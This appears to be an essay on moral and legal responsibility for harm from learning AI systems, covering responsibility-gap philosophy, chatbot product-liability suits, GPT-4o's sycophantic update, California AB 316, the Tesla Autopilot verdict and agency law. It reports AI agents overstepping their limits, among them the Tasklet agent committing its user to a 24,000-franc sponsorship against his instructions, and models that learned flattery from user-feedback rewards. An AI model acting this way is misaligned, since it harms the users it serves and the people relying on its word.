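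A developer can often measure the risk from behaviour learned before release by testing, as with the shop's trained model. The estimate remains useful as long as the model stays the same and real customers resemble those in the tests.

Once a system starts changing, the estimate can go out of date without anyone noticing. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated still behaved steadily in the last test before its collapse. But the kind of harm was foreseeable, because anyone who lets customer ratings shape an agent's memory can expect it to start granting refunds too easily. The same applies to Matthias's galloping robot dog. Its makers may not have foreseen the gallop, but they were selling families with children a robot that could change how it walked. They could have foreseen a collision and limited its speed, so the example is not a clear case of a responsibility gap.

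Whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it is described. Almost any machine may foreseeably hurt someone, but nobody would foresee a robot galloping into a toddler to save its battery. A fair description is probably specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as a speed limit. Self-modification can increase the range of things a system might do, which makes it more likely that some harm will fit no description anyone should have thought of. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may then be a gap in responsibility.

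### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumed that gaps exist and argued that people in a suitable position can close them by declaring themselves responsible. The main objection is that no one can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener's later *AI and Responsibility* answers this objection by arguing that some responsibility already existed.

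On this account, a person must answer for a harm, even if she did nothing wrong, when she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. This follows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck and no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. The explanation may be only that he did his best and failed.

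With AI, many people can be in the lorry driver's position at once. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a car speed up on clear roads but sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. But no one can call everybody involved to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. A declaration helps because no one has to single out a person who volunteers.

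This gives sensible results for the trained refund model. The developer and the shop both contributed to the wrongful refusal and had a duty to guard against such refusals. The employees whose old chats became training data also contributed, but they had no such duty. After release, more people contribute. The customers whose dubious claims led the agent to write its new rule helped cause the kettle refusal, though it was not their job to prevent it. The company that trained the underlying model is a harder case, because it may have had no duty concerning a rule that the shop allowed the agent to write. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares a general duty to guard against its normal risks, which would probably cover that company.

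A developer who declares that it is responsible for a fixed model knows roughly what it is accepting. Making the same declaration for an agent that will rewrite its own instructions is closer to guaranteeing another person's debts.

Critics may say that there is still no one to blame. Kiener answers that a gap exists only where something is needed as well as missing, since no one complains that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets. If people reliably answered for harm from AI, he doubts that we would also need to blame them, except where their answers revealed a fault. This is persuasive for a single accident, but if a company said after each of ten similar accidents that it had done its best, people would reasonably start to doubt it.

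### Whether a gap exists, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create a distinct responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people can extend existing practices of holding others responsible to cover AI, partly by correcting the system itself. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that such gaps also come up in debates about governments and companies, and many of the standard cases are large disasters caused by people. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think that researchers often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions about what responsibility is unstated.

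Königs allows that responsibility gaps may exist but asks when they occur. He describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor precisely predict, and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. A gap can therefore open only where no one was careless or malicious, and he thinks those who defend the idea have not said what such cases look like.

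He uses the same point against the fear that a gap would remove the pressure to make machines safe. A gap never excuses carelessness, so careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. In 2016 Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller thought it could accept similar failures from AI if the risks were as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI.

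Their objection has less force for fixed models. Developers can compare training data, test results and known failures across products, and a standard of care can develop from those comparisons, as one did for bridges. It is harder to say how often the owner of a self-editing agent should read its files, or how much change should prompt new tests. Until there is some agreement on this, an owner who never reads the files may be careless without anyone being able to show it.

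An owner like that is not really in a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a man who steps in chewing gum. Someone dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but he will never find out who. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* similarly proposes separate terms for difficulty identifying who is to blame and for cases in which control lies in the wrong place. With self-modified conduct, both problems seem more common than the pure gap Matthias described. The first calls for better records, and the second for giving someone the power to stop the system.

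Some recent papers spread responsibility more widely. *The Possibility of Moral Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026 by two philosophers in Iran, treats responsibility as shared by people and institutions. BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* reports on a South Korean proposal to give AI systems a share too. Such proposals might reduce the chance that no one answers for a harm, but they raise Kiener's problem of whom to ask first again.

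### Blame and compensation

Matthias chose to treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. This makes the gap look larger than it is, because victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame. Königs separates the two and notes that it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they do not deserve blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues also distinguish responsibility gaps from liability gaps.

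Suppose everyone took all reasonable care with the galloping robot and it still injured the child. No one deserves blame, but the child needs treatment, and the manufacturer or its insurer could pay for it. Strict product liability already works this way for many defective products. Even in the first Mars example, where no one is responsible for the loss of the vehicle, taxes or insurance would cover the cost.

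Someone can also be to blame for a loss that no one is legally required to compensate. The executive stuck on the 34th floor loses money, and Matthias mentions German law as one under which no one might be liable for the loss. This would be true even if the lift's manufacturer had been careless and deserved blame.

The two gaps tend to occur together when compensation depends on proving negligence, since a victim who cannot show that anyone was careless gets nothing. The danger is greater when a system modifies itself. If a model's weights are fixed, an expert can examine the same model that caused the harm. But an agent may have rewritten its instructions several times since then, and if no one kept the old versions, the evidence of carelessness may be gone. A legislature can close the gap in compensation by making someone pay regardless of fault, but if a system changes after sale, the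 legislature has to decide whether the company that sold it or the owner who let it change should pay.

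## Learned conduct and the developer: the chatbot lawsuits

In the United States, someone injured by a product can often rely on strict liability, which requires her to show that the product had a defect and that the defect hurt her. What a programmer was thinking matters much less than it did in Singapore, so product liability looks like a promising way to deal with behaviour that no one wrote. Families have been suing chatbot companies on this basis since 2024. Courts have decided few of the many allegations in these cases, and the only jury findings discussed here come from a lawsuit about a car.

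### Three kinds of defect

Product liability is mostly state law, and most states recognise three kinds of defect. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a loose wire that isn't in the design. It has a design defect if the factory made it exactly as drawn but the spout sends steam over the user's hand. It has a warning defect if the manufacturer didn't warn buyers about a danger they would not guess, such as running it empty.

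A manufacturing defect is hard to find in a trained model, because every customer uses an identical copy of the weights. If the shop's refund assistant tells one person that a faulty kettle is safe to use, it will tend to tell others the same. A plaintiff could argue that the training went wrong, perhaps by comparing the model with the developer's published specification. But the chatbot cases have mostly been about design and warnings.

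The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

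The first test suits learned conduct because nobody has to explain how the model came to behave as it did. An ordinary parent presumably does not expect a homework helper to discourage a teenager from confiding in his family. But people's expectations of a new kind of product are vague, and most people know that chatbots make mistakes.

The second test requires more technical evidence. For the shop's decision table, the alternative design is the same table with two rows swapped. For a trained model, it might be different training data, a different way of scoring replies, or a filter that hands dangerous conversations to a person. Changing the training also changes thousands of other answers, so the developer can argue that the alternative would have been worse at something else. The two sides may end up comparing the error rates of whole models.

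Since both tests refer to what was foreseeable, strict liability for design is less strict than it sounds, and the risk-utility test overlaps a lot with negligence. The main difference is that the jury judges the product rather than its makers' conduct, so a developer that tested its model diligently and still released a defective one could lose.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Before a court could apply either test to a chatbot, it had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first prominent ruling on that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

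Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he mostly talked to ones from *Game of Thrones*. According to Garcia, he became addicted within a few months and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after talking to that character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

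In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Florida's rule on strict liability does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere had refused to treat the contents of video games or the texts of *Dungeons & Dragons* as products. But a Florida court had allowed a claim that Lyft's app was defective because it distracted a driver, since that claim was about the app and not any idea it conveyed.

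Conway drew the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide were content. Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects, so the family could still rely on the conversations to explain how the design caused harm.

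The first three complaints are about ordinary software that someone could have written, unlike the mannerisms. Garcia alleged that characters stutter, write "Uhm", and often insist that they are real people. A language model can pick up such habits from human dialogue without anyone writing them in, and they consist of words, just as the remarks about suicide do. The distinction makes most sense if a particular sentence counts as expression and a tendency across many conversations counts as design. Conway did not put it that way, but if later courts do, learned conduct will fit product law fairly well, because a developer can measure and change a tendency without having written any of the sentences.

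The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in 2024 about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful.

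The more a developer stresses that no one chose the chatbot's words, the harder it is to claim that they express anyone's message. Garcia faced a milder version of this problem, because a company that deliberately shapes how a character talks looks a little like an author.

On negligence, the defendants said they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Conway accepted that they had never had custody of him, but held that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia's evidence of foreseeability included the history of LaMDA, a language model that the two founders had worked on at Google. Google's employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and in 2021 the company refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety policies. Its employees had predicted this kind of harm, though no one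 there could have predicted the particular conversations with Sewell.

Google remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI was first built at Google, which later supplied the computing power to run it. Conway let the claim continue on these allegations, but noted that alleging only that the founders used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. The company that trained the model behind the shop's refund assistant could face a similar claim, and much would depend on how closely it had worked with the shop.

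The parties settled in January 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the order extends to chatbots the reasoning about design that courts had already applied to social media. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The order helps later plaintiffs mainly by letting them demand evidence about how a company designed its chatbot.

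### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

To win at trial, plaintiffs would have to connect a chatbot's tendency with a decision about its design. OpenAI made such a connection itself in May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The update had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

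OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a combination of reward signals scores the model's replies. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. People at OpenAI choose the signals and how much each one counts.

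The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about giving up his job to sell kettles. The main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores the frank reply at 0.3 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.70 to 0.58. If each signal counts for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.55. The flattering reply wins because someone changed the proportions,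 although no one wrote a flattering sentence or asked for one.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its deployment tests measured it. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new signal rewarded.

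OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

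This is OpenAI's own account and only an early assessment. The company did not publish the weighting of its signals or show how much each change had contributed, and outsiders could not repeat the training. Still, a company has little reason to invent such mistakes, and a plaintiff could criticise the decisions described. People added the feedback signal, left sycophancy out of the release tests and overrode the testers. The risk-utility test also requires an alternative design, and the earlier version, which OpenAI had been running until that week, was one.

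### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

The best-known case against OpenAI also concerns GPT-4o, but not the withdrawn update. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, before that update was released. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions for doing so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their claim that it systematically isolated him from the people close to him.

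Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, has seven counts. Four of them are for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so the parents can still argue that the product was defective if they cannot prove carelessness. The design choices they blame include a memory that carried personal details between conversations, human-sounding expressions of empathy, and a tendency to agree with the user. Engineers added the memory as a feature, while the other two are largely learned.

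OpenAI responded in November 2025, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). To support this, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. But the parents could use the first point against OpenAI, since a product that responds to signs of danger more than 100 times and then keeps talking may lack a necessary safeguard. No court has yet decided between these interpretations.

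The rulings so far have mostly been about procedure. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a separate case go ahead, in which the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself claims that ChatGPT drove him to do so. According to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), Seeborg saw "substantial doubt" that a state case brought by the mother's estate would resolve the federal one. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

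New cases have arrived much faster than rulings. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits then pending against the company. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more. They coordinated their suits and used the same outside lawyers, but each state sued in its own courts.

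According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The main charge avoids much of the difficulty with learned conduct, because people at the company wrote and approved its statements about safety. The states would still have to prove that those statements were false, which requires evidence of how the models behave.

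Private plaintiffs filed five cases in the same week. One is a proposed class action in federal court about children's data. The other four are in San Francisco, and the lawyers expect them to join the coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over several months. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say long conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. No court has tested these allegations. If the account of Habib's health is right, OpenAI could not easily repeat its argument from Raine, which relies on earlier risk factors.

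### California bars one defence

OpenAI did not argue in that filing that ChatGPT acted on its own. California no longer allows that defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added a section to the state's Civil Code. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff, so it covers deployers as well as developers. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

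Legislators worried about the doctrine of intervening cause. Under this doctrine, someone who carelessly creates a danger can sometimes escape liability if an independent force later breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm. A defendant might argue that a model's decision was such a force. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which this argument had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada described its chatbot as a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

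Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence of how an AI system behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025, and the final version expressly preserves three kinds of argument. Suppose the refund assistant tells a Californian customer that her faulty kettle is safe to use, and it burns her. The model's developer cannot argue that the model gave the advice on its own. It can still try to show that she had decided to keep using the kettle before she asked (causation), that no one could reasonably have expected such advice (foreseeability), or that the shop was partly at fault for removing a safety instruction (comparative fault). She still has to prove everything she would have had to prove without the bill.

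The barred argument is hard to separate from the second permitted one, because "the model did it on its own" and "no one could have foreseen that the model would do it" often describe the same event. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the bill, cited another committee's view that the bill was meant to rule out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably. The final text allows evidence on that point. A developer can therefore still present Matthias's claim that no one can predict a learning machine to a Californian jury, but only as evidence about what the developer should have expected.

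Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reads the act as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy by itself breaks the chain of accountability. It advises companies to document who is responsible for what, because they can still argue about each other's fault. The act probably changes little for a model with fixed weights, since the developer could test the model and chose to release it. It might matter more for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because a court could otherwise treat the agent's edit as an independent cause.

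### A jury divides the fault

A Florida jury had to divide fault between a manufacturer and a user in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accepted.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but it neither warned him nor braked. It drove through the junction and hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and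 Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

McGee admitted that he would have seen the junction clearly if he had been watching the road, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew he was responsible for driving safely with Autopilot on, but he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

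The plaintiffs said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Only the third safeguard concerned how the car reacted to what it detected. The other two, like the missing age check in Garcia, were limits that engineers could have placed around the system whether or not anyone could explain its individual decisions.

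Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim before trial (WSHB, *Benavides v. Tesla*) but let the jury decide on the design. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together is about a third of total losses of roughly $129 million. It also has to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The jury thought the driver, McGee, was twice as responsible as Tesla, but his share of the fault reduced only the compensation, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total.

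Tesla argued after the trial that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the injuries. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court.

In its brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. Braking for hazards outside the lane could also make a car stop for things that aren't there, and another car might then hit it from behind. Florida law requires courts to judge a product by the knowledge available when it was made, but that includes what engineers knew how to do, not only what other manufacturers were selling.

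The evidence for the three safeguards varies in strength. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway. The case for better monitoring seems stronger. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, federal investigators recommended that carmakers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla also had a record of McGee's driving habits. A chatbot company that stores a user's conversations could face the same argument, because it has a chance to notice a dangerous pattern that it could not have predicted when it trained the model.

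The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in its July 2026 update.

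## Agents acting for someone: the Davos sponsorship and agency law

The chatbot lawsuits and the Autopilot case are about injuries and deaths. An AI agent can also do harm by agreeing to something in its user's name, even while the user is asleep.

Before going to bed one evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to help him get into the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He wanted to give a speech there, or at least have coffee with some of the people attending. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had succeeded, but it had also agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to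 pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

Heyneman could not pay what the agent had promised. When he told the organisers, their response was a threat to keep him out of Davos altogether. In the end he got in for just under 4,000 euros, about 15% of the promised amount. The dispute seems to have ended there, without a lawsuit.

The agent was Tasklet, made by the San Francisco company Shortwave, so Shortwave is the developer and Heyneman the deployer. If a court had to decide who should pay the 24,000 francs, it could choose Shortwave or Heyneman, or leave the organisers unpaid.

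### Whether a program can be an agent

Agency law has long governed deals that one person makes for another. A principal asks an agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, does not treat software as an agent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes its statement that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt adds that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that legal scholars disagree about whether excluding software is right.

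The exclusion does not help Heyneman. If Tasklet is only an instrument, like a phone, its message to the businessman was Heyneman's message. American courts generally judge an agreement by what the other side could reasonably understand, so a clear acceptance might bind him even though he was asleep at the time. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which confirms that a person and an "electronic agent" can form a contract. He could plead mistake, as Quoine did in Singapore, but a five-figure fee for a Davos sponsorship is not an obvious error in the way that a price 250 times the market rate is.

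With a human assistant, Heyneman could at least argue that the assistant had no authority to agree. It would be odd if he lost that argument by using software, so a court might borrow the rules of agency anyway and ask whether he would owe the money if a person had sent the same messages. (Swiss law might govern the real deal. The rules below are American.)

### Actual authority: what Heyneman asked for

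An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent reasonably takes the request to include. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a manager tells an assistant at 3 pm to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The manager never mentioned FedEx or a price, but the assistant probably had authority because the job was urgent and FedEx is a common choice, so the manager has to cover the cost.

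Implied authority can extend quite far. Desai and Riedl cite a case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport. The Davos organisers could similarly argue that a request for a speaking slot includes authority to pay for one, because sponsors often get slots. But $31,000 is a lot of money for a tiny company, and Heyneman had said he would be content with coffee. An agent who is unsure what the principal wants sometimes has a duty to ask, as Kolt notes, and a sensible human assistant would have waited until morning to do so.

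The wording of the request would matter. "Get me on stage, and try to keep it cheap" lets the agent agree to some fee, but "don't spend anything without asking me" does not. Shortwave's founder told CBS News that problems can arise when a user's prompt gives an agent conflicting instructions. A human agent could make the same excuse with some force, because a principal who gives muddled orders takes the risk that the agent will reasonably misread them.

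The legal test refers to what the agent believed, which is awkward to apply to a program. One solution, which Kolt attributes to the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, is to apply an objective standard and ignore what went on inside the software. Under that standard, Tasklet almost certainly lacked actual authority, so Heyneman would owe nothing on this ground.

The organisers would then lose the fee they expected. If a human assistant had made the deal, the organisers could have sued the assistant, because people who claim to act for someone else implicitly promise that they have authority to do so. A program has no money, and no one can sue it.

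### Apparent authority: what the businessman could see

The organisers have a better argument in apparent authority. This doctrine binds a principal to a deal he never authorised if something he did led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. Desai and Riedl explain that without this protection for outsiders, principals could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the rest, and no one could safely do business with an agent.

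An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. Even if the software wrote that it was Heyneman's AI assistant and could sign for him, the businessman would still need some sign of that authority from Heyneman himself. Heyneman had given some sign by letting the program contact strangers and negotiate for him. Whether that was enough depends on what business people expect an AI assistant to be able to agree to, and in January 2026 they had had little time to form such expectations.

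It is also unclear whether the businessman knew he was texting with software. If he thought he was writing to Heyneman himself, he had no reason to wonder about anyone's authority, and a court would probably treat the messages as Heyneman's own. Under either version, Heyneman would owe the full 24,000 francs and have to try to recover it from Shortwave.

A developer could prevent most of this with little effort. Desai and Riedl point out that a human agent may or may not tell outsiders who the principal is and what the agent may agree to, and that the law can only penalize the agent afterwards for not telling them. Software can be built to disclose both every time. If Tasklet had opened each conversation with a notice that it was a program and could not commit Heyneman to any payment, the businessman could hardly have relied on its promise.

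### Ratification: what Heyneman did the next morning

An unauthorised deal becomes binding if the principal accepts it afterwards, either in words or by conduct such as keeping the benefits. Generally, the principal must know the important facts and must accept the whole deal or none of it. If Heyneman had read the messages, said nothing, and turned up in Davos as a sponsor, he would have owed all 24,000 francs. But he told the organisers that he could not pay. The 4,000 euros look like the price of a new, smaller deal, so he probably did not ratify the original one.

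Some deployers choose to accept their software's mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention a company, built largely with AI tools, whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. Its head honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Heyneman could not afford even one sponsorship, while a retailer can often absorb the loss from a few underpriced sales.

Ratification gives deployers a practical reason to read what their agents have sent. A deployer who checks every morning can disown a bad deal before the other side has spent much in reliance on it. One who never checks does not ratify a deal merely by not knowing about it, but his claim not to have known becomes less believable the longer he enjoys the benefits.

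### An employer's liability, and the frolic

Authority determines who owes money under a contract, but other rules apply if an agent does damage. Suppose that Tasklet, while looking for a free slot, had sent so many requests that it crashed the organisers' booking system, and the organisers had to pay for repairs.

An employer is usually vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employee was disobeying orders. The employer also remains liable during a detour, the legal term for a small departure from the job. If a florist's driver goes a few streets out of his way for a sandwich and hits a cyclist, he is still on the florist's business, so the florist is liable. If he abandons the deliveries and drives to the coast for the weekend, he is on a frolic, and he alone is liable for any accident there.

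If a court compared Tasklet to an employee, Heyneman would pay for the crashed booking system, because the agent was doing the job he gave it. He would not pay if the agent had used the organisers' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which has nothing to do with speaking at Davos. A human employee would still be personally liable for the mining. With software there is no employee to sue, so the organisers would have to claim against Shortwave or bear the cost themselves.

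A court could also compare Tasklet to an independent contractor, such as a builder hired to put up a wall. Someone who specifies only the result and leaves the methods to the contractor is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Heyneman asked for a result and chose none of the steps, so on this comparison he would not pay for the booking system either.

He might still be liable for his own carelessness. Kolt explains that under the Restatement, principals are liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent if the harm was foreseeable. Letting a program negotiate overnight with strangers, with no limit on what it could promise, might well count as poor supervision.

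### Moffatt v. Air Canada and Mobley v. Workday

The two best-known decisions on software that acts for a company did not need most of these agency-law rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian case in which the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the airline's website, which said customers could not claim the reduction after travelling.

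Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This was a strange argument, because one of the main purposes of agency law is to make companies answer for their representatives. The tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the website, so it did not need to decide what the chatbot had authority to say. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another, and it awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation.

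The Davos organisers could not rely on this decision with much confidence. Moffatt was a consumer using the official website of the company he was buying from, whereas the businessman received messages from a stranger, in a trade where people normally confirm a large commitment before counting on it.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, uses agency law differently. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, although it was not the employer.

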